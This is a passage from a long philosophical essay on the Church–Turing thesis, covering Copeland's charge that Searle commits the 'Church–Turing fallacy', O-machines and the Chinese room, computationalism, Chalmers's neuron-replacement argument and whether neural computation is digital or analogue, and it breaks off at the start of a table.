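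Copeland assigns hypothesis 2 to Searle, which is roughly right. But by a perfect simulation Copeland means one that can give the state of the brain to any number of decimal places, at moments as close together as anyone likes. Searle says only that a computer can simulate the brain "in the same sense" as weather systems or the stock market, and no existing simulation of those is anywhere near perfect. Searle also came to think that whether the brain is a digital computer has no factual answer, so he would not simply deny that it is one. The physicist Roger Penrose holds hypothesis 3, in a form so strong that it rules out O-machines as well.

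If Hypothesis 4 were true, the brain would be a digital computing machine that follows a finite program, yet no Turing machine could simulate it. A program that explained thinking could in principle run on other hardware with a suitable oracle. Functionalism would be right that a mental state is defined by the role it plays and not the material it is made of. So a proof that Turing machines cannot simulate the brain would not refute the view that the brain computes.

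Copeland offers no evidence that any brain is an O-machine. He says that science must decide among the five, and Searle's paragraph would settle in advance that one of the first two is true. Copeland adds that Turing machines once seemed unbuildable too. According to Robin Gandy, before Turing came across electronics, someone asked him whether a universal machine could be built, and he answered dismissively that it would have to be as big as the Albert Hall. The comparison favors O-machines too much, though, because a clerk in 1936 could already do every operation of a Turing machine, and the only doubt was whether a machine could do them reliably on a large scale. By contrast, nobody has an example of a physical process that does what a halting oracle does.

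### The same slip in other writers

Copeland saw others make Searle's mistake so often that he named it the Church–Turing fallacy, in the hope of stamping it out. The fallacy is to infer, from the Church–Turing thesis or from a theorem of Church's or Turing's, that a Turing machine can simulate the brain. Someone can believe this for other reasons without committing the fallacy.

His clearest example comes from two of Searle's opponents, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland. In *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), published in *Scientific American* alongside Searle's own article, they correctly state the thesis that every effectively computable function is recursively computable, and explain that a function is effectively computable if there is a "rote" procedure for finding its output. They add Turing's result that a universal machine can compute any recursively computable function.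 Both claims concern only functions with rote procedures, but the Churchlands then say that the two together entail that a standard computer, with enough memory and time, can compute "any rule-governed input-output function" and display "any systematic pattern of responses to the environment whatsoever". The halting function is rule-governed, and a device that answered questions about halting correctly would be responding systematically to its environment, but Turing's work implies that a standard computer can't do this.

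The Churchlands apply this to the Turing test, in which a machine has to produce typed conversation that a judge cannot tell from a person's. They say that nobody knows what function a person's conversation follows, but that the results of Church and Turing show that a machine could compute it, "whatever that (presumably effective) function might be". The words in brackets make the inference valid, because the thesis applies to effective functions. But whether this function is effective is the point in dispute, and the thesis applies only if it is.

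The Churchlands could have reached their conclusion about the Turing test without Church's thesis. If the conversation has a maximum length, the judge can type only finitely many things, and a Turing machine could store a suitable reply to each. But a machine that looks up its replies is not simulating anything that goes on in a brain.

In an earlier paper, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the Churchlands assumed "with some safety" that what the mind-brain does is computable, and concluded that a computer can in principle simulate it. If "computable" means "computable by an effective method", the assumption is not safe, because the argument needs to establish it. If "computable" means only that the mind-brain follows rules, the assumption may be safe, but the Church–Turing thesis does not apply to everything that follows rules.

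Johnson-Laird's case is subtler, because his list of three positions allows for mental processes that no Turing machine can simulate. But he argues that if consciousness can be explained scientifically and the Church–Turing thesis is correct, then either functionalism is true and consciousness is a computational process, or functionalism is false and a program could still model consciousness as it models the weather. This would mean that someone who thinks consciousness involves uncomputable processes must reject either the Church–Turing thesis or the possibility of a scientific explanation. They can keep both, because the thesis is about what clerks can calculate, and a science that used the halting function to describe neurons would not enable any clerk to compute it.

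Other writers exaggerate what Turing machines can do without mentioning the brain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote in 1991 that Turing had proven that his universal machine "can compute any function that any computer, with any architecture, can compute". Turing proved only that it can compute any function that any *Turing machine* can compute, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Dennett's statement is true of every computer anyone has built, which perhaps explains why the mistake is easy to make. But Turing's proof doesn't establish that it is true of every computer that someone could build.

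The standard vocabulary also makes the mistake easier. Most authors treat "algorithm" and "effective procedure" as synonyms, so they have no word for a procedure that a machine can follow but an unaided person cannot, and the possibility is easy to overlook. In *The Broad Conception of Computation*, Copeland proposes using "algorithm" for any finite set of instructions that some machine's basic operations can carry out, and "effective procedure" only for those a person could carry out unaided.

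### Can a charitable reading save Searle's argument?

Searle evidently knew what the thesis was about, since in the same lecture he applies it to a person doing long division. So perhaps by "a precise enough characterization as a set of steps" he meant steps that a person could take by rote.

On this reading, Searle's statement of the thesis is harmless, since O-machines no longer count. But he also needs the premise that the brain's operations have a characterisation of this kind, which now means that a person with enough paper could work out by rote what a brain will do. Searle gives no argument for this premise. One could argue for it from physics, if the laws that govern neurons are equations that a person can solve by rote to any accuracy required, and many scientists would find that plausible. But it is a conclusion about nature, and it does not follow from the meaning of "Church's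 thesis".

Another reading takes the words "some description" very broadly. In Searle's own extreme example, the wall behind him is running the WordStar word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the right structure. If descriptions like that count, it follows trivially that the brain can be simulated. But we would learn no more from the simulation about what the brain will do next than we learn about the wall by running WordStar. Searle's comparison with the weather suggests that he meant something more useful.

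None of these readings makes Searle's conclusion both substantial and trivial to prove. He would do better to drop the reference to Church and base his answer on how well computers have simulated other physical systems, though this evidence would make it probable rather than "obvious".

### Does Searle confuse simulating with computing?

Searle's text does not support the looser charge that he confuses the claim that a computer can simulate the brain with the claim that the brain computes. He opens his lecture by separating the two questions, and he answers them differently. He uses his typewriter example to argue that a good simulation of a process is no reason to think that the process is a computation.

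Petters and Jung (2018), in *From the Chinese Room Argument to the Church-Turing Thesis*, come close to making the charge. They say Searle starts from the claim that a Turing machine can implement any algorithm and then suggests that the brain is a universal Turing machine. That step does appear in his text, but as part of the "Primal Story", his account of why other people find cognitivism attractive, and he spends the rest of the lecture attacking it.

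The term "Church–Turing fallacy" may have encouraged the confusion, because not everyone uses it for the same mistake. Copeland uses it for concluding from the thesis that a Turing machine can simulate the brain, while the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, uses it for concluding that computationalism is true. Searle commits the fallacy only in Copeland's sense. He thought the thesis showed that a computer could simulate the brain, but he did not think that it, or anything else, showed that the brain computes.

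### What the clerk in the Chinese room can do

Copeland also uses O-machines to show that the Chinese room argument has a narrower scope than Searle gives it. The argument requires a person to carry out every step of the program by hand or, in one version, in his head. A person can do this with an ordinary computer's program, because Turing modelled his machine on a human clerk. But an O-machine's program includes steps that no unaided clerk can carry out. A Turing machine can't work out the oracle's answers, so by the real Church–Turing thesis a clerk can't work them out by rote either.

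So if the brain were an O-machine, and understanding Chinese were a matter of running the right O-machine program, the Chinese room argument could not show otherwise. O-machine programs are also purely formal, but Searle cannot rule them out on that ground alone. He relies on the room to show that a purely formal program is not enough for understanding, and a person in the room could not carry out these programs.

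Putting an oracle in the room is a natural way for Searle to extend the thought experiment. The clerk would write a string of symbols on a slip of paper, post it into a sealed box, and read off a 1 or a 0. He would still understand no Chinese, and it is hard to see how a box that returns single digits could supply the understanding he lacks. But the extension gives up an advantage of the original case, where Searle could say that the computer had nothing he lacked, and could even memorise the rules and do without the room. With the oracle, a critic can reply that the clerk is only one component of the system, and Searle can't answer by doing the box's part himself.

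The gap is real but narrow, because a clerk could follow every existing computer program, given enough time, and every program that Searle's opponents had in mind. Copeland also objects more generally that the clerk's failure to understand doesn't entail that the whole system fails to understand, and this objection applies to ordinary programs as well.

### Programs that interact with the world

Some writers think that some programs are beyond the reach of the Church–Turing thesis even without oracles. The thesis covers methods that take a finite input and deliver an output. But operating systems, air traffic control systems and self-driving cars run indefinitely and keep receiving new input. Goldin and Wegner (2002) conclude in *Paraconsistency of Interactive Computation* that interactive systems can solve problems that Turing machines cannot.

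Goldin and Wegner give the example of a car that has to drive itself home from work. If it must compute all its steering in advance, it needs a map showing every pothole and even every grain of sand, since tiny disturbances can have large effects on its course. It also needs to know how the wind will blow and what every pedestrian and driver on the way will do. Goldin and Wegner think it would be fatalism to suppose that anyone could calculate this. But if the car has a video camera and steers as it goes, the problem is solvable. They infer that interaction is a more powerful kind of computation.

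The example shows that a car with a camera has more *information* than a car without one. The blindfolded car would do no better with an oracle for the halting function, and a Turing machine connected to the camera could compute the same steering signals as any other computer. More generally, if a program receives inputs *i*<sub>1</sub>, *i*<sub>2</sub>, *i*<sub>3</sub> and so on, and responds after each, its response after the *n*th input depends on its instructions and on everything it has received so far, so it is a function *f*(*i*<sub>1</sub>, …, *i*<sub>*n*</sub>). If the program is an ordinary one, a Turing machine can compute *f*. It doesn't matter that nobody knows the later inputs in advance, or that they depend on the earlier responses, because *f* covers every sequence that might arrive.

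The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes the objection by parody in *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*. He imagines spending a decade arguing that the Church–Turing thesis fails because Turing machines can't toast bread, and that computer science needs a new model with toasting as a basic operation. He replies that nobody ever claimed a Turing machine could deal with the outside world without suitable peripherals. With the right ones, it can run a toaster or communicate. Prasse and Rittgen had already argued in *Why Church's Thesis Still Holds* (1998) that Wegner meant something different by computability from Church and Turing, and that the Church–Turing thesis was unaffected. Cockshott and Michaelson, in *Are There New Models of Computation?* (2007), had rejected a later version of Wegner's claim that interactive machines outdo Turing machines.

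One of Copeland's own examples raises the same issue. He describes a Turing machine that receives the digits of two real numbers one at a time, along two input lines, and adds them as they arrive. If the sum is an uncomputable number, no Turing machine could produce that output by itself. Copeland counts this as computing something that is not computable in Turing's sense, since the machine produces its output by following a program. But the machine only adds, and the uncomputability comes from its inputs. In the same way, whatever an interactive program does that a Turing machine working alone could not do comes from its surroundings.

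Petters and Jung accept much of this. They say that interaction adds no new computable functions and that they are not proposing hypercomputation. But they claim that interactive programs fall outside the scope of the thesis, and that this limits the Chinese room argument. They compare the original room to a computer of the 1950s, which took in a batch of punched cards, worked through them and printed a result. They think Searle relies on the Church–Turing thesis to generalize from this simple case to all programs. If he can't rely on it, his argument does not extend to a program that deals with constant interruptions, keeps notes, or examines its own workings.

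But Searle needs only the converse of the thesis, and a person can follow an interactive program by rote too. Messages can come through the door at any time. The clerk can switch tasks when the rules tell him to, write notes to himself, and replace some of his rules with new ones that arrive from outside. He would be far too slow to drive a car, but Searle holds that speed is irrelevant to whether something understands. O-machine programs, by contrast, contain steps that the clerk can't take.

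Petters and Jung's most interesting suggestion is that the clerk's instructions might tell him to look for patterns in his own use of the rules, such as which rules tend to occur together or which ones mean that a task is nearly over. They think he would then be learning about a kind of meaning that emerges from the processing itself. He might learn a great deal about the rules this way, but he could know that rule 12 usually follows rule 7 without knowing that a certain character means "hamburger". They add that people outside might help him connect the patterns with the characters. But if he learned Chinese that way, it would be because he is a person whom people can teach, and Searle never denied that people can learn Chinese.

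In a later preprint, *We should only look for the Computational Mind…*, Petters and Jung (2024) restate their case in terms of expressive power, meaning the processes and structures a formalism can represent rather than the functions it can compute. They list seven features that add expressive power, including concurrency, genuine randomness and access to a clock. They compare Turing-style computation to bricks and a whole computer system to a house. All bricks, whether clay or concrete, are equivalent for building purposes, but it doesn't follow that all houses are equivalent.

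There is some truth in this. Different formalisms agree about which functions on whole numbers are computable, but they can disagree about functions that take other programs as inputs. In a comment under Aaronson's post, Neel Krishnaswami gives the example of an operation that takes two programs and returns "true" if either of them does, even if the other runs for ever. A Turing machine can perform it, because it receives the two programs as text and can alternate between them, running a few steps of each at a time. In Church's lambda calculus one can only apply a program, not inspect it, so one would have to choose which to run first, and might wait for ever.

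Psychologists studying how people switch between tasks or respond to events as they happen therefore have good reason to use richer models than Turing machines, and the Church–Turing thesis is no argument against them. But these models do not put the mind beyond what a Turing machine can simulate. That would require something in the brain or its surroundings to behave in a way that no Turing machine can calculate, as an oracle does.

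## Computationalists: the mind is explained by computation

Computationalists can give up Searle's version of Church's thesis without losing much. Their main argument, that computation explains how a physical thing can think, rests on facts about minds and brains. Some have still tried to reach the same conclusion more quickly from the Church–Turing thesis.

### Neurons as logic gates

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published the first theory of mind and brain to use Turing's notion of computation. A neuron either fires or does not, so they treated each firing as a statement that is either true or false. In their model, time passes in equal steps, and a neuron fires at one step if enough of its inputs fired at the step before. A neuron with two inputs computes "and" if both inputs must fire to make it fire, and "or" if one is enough. A connection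 that stops a neuron from firing supplies "not". Networks of these neurons can evaluate any formula built from these three operations, and networks with loops can also store information about past inputs.

McCulloch and Pitts's networks are less powerful than Turing machines because they have a fixed number of states and nothing to write on. With a tape and the means to use it, they can compute exactly what Turing machines can. McCulloch and Pitts held that all neural activity is computation and that every mental activity is explained by some neural computation. As Piccinini explains in *The Computational Theory of Cognition*, a biophysics group led by Nicolas Rashevsky, to which Pitts belonged, had already begun modelling networks of neurons mathematically. McCulloch and Pitts then made the networks digital and connected them with Turing machines.

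They thought their theory gave the Church–Turing thesis a "psychological justification". If a brain can do only what such networks can do, nobody can calculate anything that a Turing machine can't. But this argument depends on their theory of the brain, which, as Piccinini notes, was not empirically plausible even in 1943. In 1951 the mathematician John von Neumann argued in the opposite direction, taking their result to prove that a finite neural network can realise any behaviour that someone can put into words "completely and unambiguously". The halting function is again a counterexample. Piccinini thinks von Neumann's remark may be the earliest instance of the Church–Turing fallacy.

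### Mental states as computational states

In the 1960s the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor developed computationalism into a philosophical theory. Behaviourists held that being in pain is being disposed to wince, groan and so on. Putnam replied with the example of "super-Spartans", who feel pain as we do but have trained themselves never to show it. Other philosophers identified pain with a particular state of the human brain, which seems to imply that a creature with a very different nervous system could not be in pain.

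Turing machines suggested an alternative, because their instructions define each state only by what the machine does in it. A brass machine and a silicon one can therefore be in the same state. Putnam proposed that mental states are defined in a similar way. On his view, pain is the state that injury usually causes, that makes whoever has it want it to stop, and that leads to a groan unless something prevents it, such as a super-Spartan's resolve.

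Putnam's view is a computational form of functionalism, but a functionalist need not think the roles that define mental states are computational. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) give the example of a biological functionalist, who might think that the role of pain includes effects on hormones and survival instincts that go beyond data processing.

Fodor used computation to explain reasoning, in which one thought leads to another that it supports, as when someone who believes that it is cold and wet concludes that it is wet. He had to explain how a physical process can respect what thoughts mean, since meaning does not exert a force on neurons. A rule that turns "P and Q" into "Q" depends only on the form of the sentences, yet it never leads from a truth to a falsehood. If thoughts are sentences in a language of thought, and the brain transforms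 them according to their form, then a mechanical process can also be rational. Fodor can accept Searle's premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, because he needs syntactic rules only to respect meaning, not to produce it.

This also gives a reason to think that computation distinguishes minds from other things. A stomach breaks down food and a storm moves air, but neither takes in symbols and transforms them according to their form. If most physical systems do not compute, then we would learn something distinctive about the brain by finding that it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, computationalism was orthodox in cognitive science for many years but has more recently been challenged by rival approaches.

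### Explaining a mind and producing one

The philosopher David Chalmers (2012) defends two claims in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993. The explanatory claim is that computation provides a general framework for explaining cognition and behaviour. The sufficiency claim, which Searle calls strong AI, is that the right computational structure is enough for having a mind.

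Chalmers uses digestion to show what the sufficiency claim adds. He grants that a stomach implements some computation, since every physical system implements at least a very simple one. But implementing that computation isn't what makes the stomach digest, since his desktop computer could implement the same one without digesting anything. By contrast, he claims that a system has a mind in virtue of the computation it implements.

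The two claims need different support. If a neuroscientist showed that certain neurons find the edges of objects by computing differences in brightness, this would help explain how we see edges, but it would leave open whether a computer that computed the same differences saw anything.

Chalmers's version of computationalism is also more modest than Fodor's. He thinks computationalists need not hold that the brain uses a language of thought, follows rules, or is a computer, and he suspects that the more specific theories are all false. He requires only that a computational description can capture how the brain's parts affect one another. This makes his explanatory claim harder to refute but also less informative, since the interacting parts of many things could be described this way. Its implications for minds in particular depend on the sufficiency claim.

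### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

Chalmers bases his argument for the sufficiency claim on causal organisation, the pattern of interaction among a system's parts, whatever the parts are made of. A property is an organisational invariant if a system keeps it through every change that preserves this pattern. Flying is not an organisational invariant, because an aeroplane moved to the ground keeps its internal organisation but no longer flies. Digestion is not one either, because if someone gradually replaced a stomach's working parts with pieces of metal that interacted in the same pattern, the result would eventually stop breaking down food.

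Chalmers claims that most mental properties are invariants, except those that depend partly on a person's surroundings, such as knowledge. He follows the philosophers David Lewis and David Armstrong in defining states such as belief and learning by their causal roles. Two systems with the same causal organisation have states with the same roles, and therefore the same beliefs, if their surroundings are suitable.

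Conscious experience is harder, because the way red looks does not seem to be a causal role. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, therefore starts from the opposite assumption and tries to show that it has implausible results. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experiences.) The argument runs:

1. Suppose that a silicon system, Robot, has the same fine-grained causal organisation as a conscious person but experiences nothing.
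2. Replace one of the person's neurons with a chip that does the same job. Tiny converters turn the electrical and chemical signals that reach it into digital ones, and turn its results back again. The rest of the brain carries on as before.
3. Replace a neighbouring neuron. The two chips can now exchange digital signals directly, so only the edge of the silicon region needs converters.
4. Continue until no neurons are left. The person has behaved normally throughout, but is now a copy of Robot and, by assumption, experiences nothing.
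5. The person's experience must therefore either have vanished all at once or have faded gradually.
6. If it vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron, or even a few molecules within it, would have switched off a whole field of experience. No known fundamental law has such jumps.
7. If it faded, there is someone halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe exclaims about the players' bright red and yellow uniforms, but he experiences only a tepid pink and a murky brown. He is rational and attentive, yet wrong about everything he is experiencing.
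8. Both outcomes are very implausible, so Robot is probably conscious after all.

Chalmers offers this as a plausibility argument, not a proof. He considers the objection that some blind patients sincerely insist they can see, and answers that their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's is not. If no chip could do a neuron's job, no silicon brain could have the same organisation as a human one, and his principle would not apply to silicon brains.

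Searle had already described a similar thought experiment in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, in which the patient might go blind, try to say so, and hear their own voice report that they see a red object. On this account the patient is not mistaken about their experience but cannot control what they say. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could produce the horrified thought. The remaining neurons behave just as they would have without the chips, and Searle would be unlikely to attribute the thought to the chips themselves. This is a good reply, because to resist it Searle would have to say that the same neurons, behaving in the same way, now produce a different thought because some of their neighbours are silicon.

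Step 7 is easier to doubt. Our evidence that rational people are usually right about their own experience comes from people whose brains have not been rebuilt. Joe's reports don't help, because he would say the same things whether or not his experience had faded. Chalmers can still argue that it would be surprising for judgement to separate from experience in this way, but it is hard to say how surprising, because we have never observed a case like Joe's. Mogensen also notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that, even if Chalmers is right, the laws of nature might allow only neurons and similar cells to have the organisation that consciousness requires.

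The fading argument does not show that Robot's experiences are the same as the person's. Suppose Robot sees blue where the person sees red. If we convert one into the other a tenth at a time, at least one of the ten steps must change the experience by a noticeable amount. Chalmers imagines installing the silicon version of that tenth beside the original, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch would make an apple look red, then blue, then red again. But the person's causal organisation would stay the same, so they would not notice, even while staring at the apple. Chalmers finds this even less believable than Joe's case.

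A brain full of chips is not yet a program on an ordinary computer, so the argument for strong AI needs another step. Chalmers imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people, who then take over one another's jobs until one of them does everything and keeps written records of the state of each part. He thinks the original causal organisation survives among the records. Integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that Chandaria and colleagues discuss, implies that it does not. On that theory, consciousness depends on how the parts of the physical hardware constrain one another, and a processor that executes instructions one at a time does not reproduce the interactions in the network it simulates. Someone who accepted this could agree that the silicon brain is conscious and still reject strong AI.

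The argument also covers only programs that reproduce the brain's organisation in fine detail, so it does not support the claim that a program understands Chinese just because it gives the right answers. Chalmers himself thinks behaviour is a weak basis for strong AI, since the right answers could come from a table of stored replies.

### Three short cuts from the Church–Turing thesis

None of these arguments depends on the Church–Turing thesis. In 2007 Piccinini examined three that do, which aim to show that Turing machines can compute the functions from neural inputs to neural outputs. That conclusion could be false because the brain is an O-machine, or because it does not compute at all.

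One argument for computationalism starts from physics. Brains are physical systems, so if Turing machines can compute whatever physical systems do, they can compute what brains do. Vann McGee argued this way in 1991, citing "Church's thesis", although the premise is a claim about physics. Piccinini objects that if the premise covers only physical systems that compute, we must already know that the brain is one of them. If it covers all physical systems, it is much more doubtful, and it applies to stomachs as much as to brains. A computationalist who relied on it could then no longer say that computation explains what is special about minds.

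If thinking consisted of following an effective procedure, the Church–Turing thesis would imply that it is Turing-computable. The philosopher Judson Webb argued in 1980 that human beings meet conditions like those in Turing's analysis of calculation. He claimed that a person has finitely many internal states and can distinguish finitely many states of the environment. Each combination of internal and environmental states determines the person's next internal state and one of a finite set of basic actions. Piccinini adds two conditions that Webb's argument needs but doesn't state: the rule from combinations to actions must be Turing-computable, and a person must go through only finitely many steps in a finite time.

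Turing had a good reason to assume finitely many states, but it applies only to calculation. Someone doing a sum must be able to tell the stages of the work apart, and must in principle be able to replace each state of mind with a written instruction of finite length. Someone recognising a face or losing their temper need not be able to do either. Neuroscientists usually describe neurons with quantities that vary continuously, which gives each neuron infinitely many possible states. Turing himself wrote in 1948 that intelligence takes initiative as well as "discipline", by which he meant the ability to follow instructions exactly.

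Webb might reply that random noise in the brain blurs very small differences, so that only finitely many states matter. Chalmers similarly doubts that a mental process could depend on the tenth decimal place of some quantity. But this would show at most that a finite description of the brain is accurate enough, not that the brain follows instructions or that describing memory as a Turing-computable function would explain how memory works.

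**From the ban on homunculi.** Daniel Dennett's argument, published in 1978, starts from a sound rule of method. A psychologist must not explain intelligence by positing a homunculus, an inner agent whose own intelligence remains unexplained. Written out, the argument seems to be:

1. The most basic parts in a psychological theory must not need intelligence to do their jobs.
2. The tasks that need no intelligence are those that "any fool can do", which are the effective ones.
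3. By the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can do whatever is effective.
4. Therefore a Turing machine can do everything that an acceptable psychological theory attributes to the basic parts of the mind.

Piccinini accepts the rule against homunculi but rejects the assumption that psychological theories must consist of procedures. One can also explain a capacity by describing the components of a mechanism, what each one does and how they are organised. A heart valve, for example, needs no intelligence and follows no procedure. The psychologist Fred Attneave stated the rule in 1961 without mentioning procedures or the Church–Turing thesis.

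The O-machines of the previous section also show a gap in step 2. A process that needs no intelligence isn't necessarily one that a person could carry out by rote. An oracle in the brain might be mindless even though no clerk could imitate it, so the rule against homunculi doesn't exclude one.

Dennett's argument does work for theories that posit effective procedures. If a psychologist claimed that people follow an effective procedure that no Turing machine can carry out, but could not explain how they follow it, Dennett could fairly say that the theory contains a homunculus. If the psychologist could explain how, the Church–Turing thesis would be false.

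The thesis therefore implies only that if the brain follows an effective procedure, that procedure is Turing-computable. If psychologists discovered that people judge grammar by unconsciously applying the exact rules of such a procedure, the thesis would imply that some Turing machine can give the same verdicts, but it would not have helped them discover that people judge grammar this way.

### The short cut in recent work on machine consciousness

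Writers on machine consciousness still use arguments of this kind. Fitz (2025), in *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, begins by distinguishing the Church–Turing thesis from its physical version. He notes that computationalists usually rely on the physical version, whether or not they say so. He also separates strong computationalism, the view that the mind is a computational system, from weak computationalism, the view that any adequate science of cognition will be computational.

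But he then says that the weak view follows naturally from the "universality of computation". He argues that any process that follows rules can be expressed computationally, and that cognition transforms representations according to rules, so cognition can always be modelled computationally. This repeats the Churchlands' mistake, since the halting function follows a rule too. Fitz later concedes that there might be non-computational theories of mind, and he discusses hypercomputation and continuous dynamics, so his survey includes possibilities that this argument leaves out.

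Chandaria and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind and several universities, identify the problem. They think computational functionalism is probably the dominant view among computer scientists, partly because of reasoning that begins with the Church–Turing thesis and goes beyond what it supports. They credit Piccinini with the name "Church–Turing fallacy", which he took from Copeland. In their view, the argument for computational functionalism needs three further claims, and someone could dispute each of them:

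- A Turing machine can in principle simulate the relevant activity of the brain.
- Hardware that we could really build can run the simulation.
- The simulation preserves whatever functional organisation mental states depend on.

The first two claims concern physics and engineering. The third belongs with the sufficiency claim because it presupposes that mental states depend on functional organisation. The Church–Turing thesis has no bearing on whether they do. Chalmers's replacement argument, if it works, would give the third claim the sort of support it needs.

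### Are neural signals digital, analogue or neither?

If there is no short cut, the evidence has to come from the brain. One argument is that neuroscience already explains a great deal by computation. Piccinini writes in *Computation and Representation in Cognitive Neuroscience* that these explanations have been so successful that cognitive neuroscience is absorbing much of psychology. If we should believe in the things that successful explanations posit, we should believe that cognition involves neural computation.

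In *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff accepts computational models as a legitimate tool for studying brains but objects to the inference that neural systems literally compute. *Comments on The Idealized Mind*, by the philosopher Corey Maley, summarises Kirchhoff's view as holding that computation is a feature of the idealised model and not of the neurons. The success of a model is compatible with this view, since storms have computational models too, so computationalists need a reason to treat neurons differently.

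Piccinini's reason, given in *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* (2021), is that the rules of neural processing depend on features such as the frequency and timing of signals, which other materials could also have. Digestion, by contrast, depends on the chemical composition of the food. Edgar Adrian and Yngve Zotterman found early evidence of such a feature when they recorded from sensory nerve fibres in frog muscle. As Romain Brette recounts in *Philosophy of the Spike* (2015), the strength of the stimulus changed how often the fibres fired. The individual electrical pulses, or spikes, are all much alike, so the fibre signals the strength by how often it fires.

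McCulloch and Pitts assumed that such signals were digital. Piccinini and Bahar (2013), in *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition*, reject this assumption but defend the general claim that neural processes are computations. Digital computation works on strings of digits, and analogue computation, as they define it, works on continuous signals. A typical train of spikes is not continuous, because it consists of separate pulses, but its rate can vary by degrees, which the digits in a string cannot. To read it as a string of 0s and 1s, one would have to divide time into slots, as McCulloch and Pitts did, and show that these slots match how the brain works. Piccinini and Bahar conclude that neural computation is *sui generis*, a distinct kind that needs its own mathematics.

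If they are right, the Church–Turing thesis is less relevant to the brain than either Searle or his opponents supposed. The thesis concerns calculation with symbols on paper, so it does not apply directly to processes that do not use strings of symbols. We also could not adopt a theory of thinking based on digital programs, such as Fodor's, without showing how neurons of this kind could run those programs.

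Maley agrees that neural computation is not digital but thinks it may be analogue. He argues in *Toward Analog Neural Computation* that the brain can still be a computer if we count analogue computation. In a piece for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, he adds that "analogue" does not mean "continuous", since some historical analogue computers used discrete values. A clock hand that moves in ticks is still analogue, because its position varies with the time it represents. In this sense, a nerve fibre that fires more often the harder a muscle is pulled also seems to be analogue, although it sends separate spikes. Much of Maley's disagreement with Piccinini and Bahar is therefore about how to define "analogue", and they agree on the more important point that the brain is not a digital computer. In a later post, *Cognitive Science and the Different Kinds of Computation*, Piccinini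 says he knows of no refutation of the 2013 argument and that informed writers more or less agree with its conclusion. He is not a neutral judge, but Maley's work supports him on this.

Other disputes are about the facts. Neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether the firing rate carries the signal or the exact timing of each spike matters, and Brette considered the question unsettled in 2015. *Cellular computation and cognition* (2023) argues that an account of neural computation should also include the cell's biochemistry, gene regulation and the shape of its branches. If so, a chip that replaced a neuron in Chalmers's experiment would have to reproduce the effects of all of these on the rest of the brain, not just the neuron's spikes.

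A more serious challenge is that the brain's material may matter after all. *The Case Against Medium Independence* (2024) argues that a system whose processing does not depend on its material never makes the fullest use of that material, and so is never the most efficient. Because energy strictly limits what nervous systems can do, we should expect evolution to have favoured processing that exploits the particular properties of neurons. This doesn't establish how any given circuit works, since a circuit might save energy by using the peculiarities of its cells and still pass on only the rate or timing of its spikes. To test Piccinini's claim, neuroscientists would have to find out, circuit by circuit, whether another material that produced the same rates and timing would have the same effects. If it usually would not, the brain's processing would depend on its material, as a stomach's does,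 more than computationalists suppose.

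## Can a Turing machine simulate the brain?

Even if brains do not compute, a Turing machine might be able to calculate what they will do. Searle thought this followed from Church's thesis. Copeland showed that it does not, but the claim could still be true because of what brains are made of and the laws of physics. Physicists and logicians have proposed several versions of the Church–Turing thesis about physical systems instead of human clerks following rules, and some of them are false.

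### From clerks to physical systems

The physicist David Deutsch thought that the original Church–Turing thesis contained a hidden claim about nature. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), he proposed that Turing's phrase "naturally be regarded as computable" should mean computable by a real physical system. His principle is that a universal computing machine operating "by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system. Such systems include any object that someone could experiment on, and therefore brains. The simulation is perfect if nobody could tell the machine from the system by preparing both in corresponding ways and comparing the statistics of the results. A machine operates by finite means if only a finite part of it changes at each step, following a finite rule that depends only on the state of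 a finite part.

Deutsch saw that his principle fails for a Turing machine simulating a classical system, because a Turing machine cannot represent most of the exact states of a continuous system. He therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that, as far as anyone knew, it could perfectly simulate every real finite system. A Turing machine can still compute every function on whole numbers that this quantum computer can.

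Deutsch regarded the principle as empirical. He wrote that there is no a priori reason why physical laws should conform to the limits of algorithms. Even addition is computable, in his view, only because the laws of physics "happen to" permit devices that add. He compared the principle to the conservation of energy, which no single observation could refute but we would give up if a well-tested theory contradicted it. If he is right, Searle should have looked to physics to decide whether a Turing machine can simulate the brain.

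Gandy's version, Thesis M, is only about machines, and Copeland's maximality thesis is a more exact replacement for it. Gandy's 1980 theorem about machines with discrete parts covers only devices that satisfy four principles. For example, a device must be built from a limited number of types of basic part, and what happens to each part must depend only on its surroundings. Roughly, this means only finitely many situations can arise in any neighbourhood, so a finite table can list what happens next in each. A Turing machine can then work through the neighbourhoods one at a time, as it can with the Game of Life.

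Gandy's theorem is mathematical, but he also needed the doubtful claim that every discrete deterministic device satisfies his principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principles exclude some algorithms whose parts are not synchronized and certain hypothetical computers that exploit gravity. It is also unclear whether the principles cover brains, since the usual models of neurons use continuous quantities.

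Piccinini calls the two readings of McGee's premise about physics the Modest thesis and the Bold thesis. The Modest thesis covers only the functions that physical systems *compute*. It is close to the maximality thesis, and he finds it plausible for any device that people could build and use. The Bold thesis covers every function whose values a physical system generates, so it applies to brains whether or not they compute. It is much harder to defend as a claim about exact values.

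Most of the difficulty comes from requiring the simulation to be exact. In *Simulation Quantization*, Wolman (2015) quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who wanted a computer that would do "exactly the same as nature" and treated numerical approximation as a separate subject. Copeland and Shagrir describe a careful form of the simulation thesis that requires only approximation, which they call the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis after Deutsch and the physicist Stephen Wolfram.

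| Claim | Systems it covers | What a Turing machine would have to do | Status |
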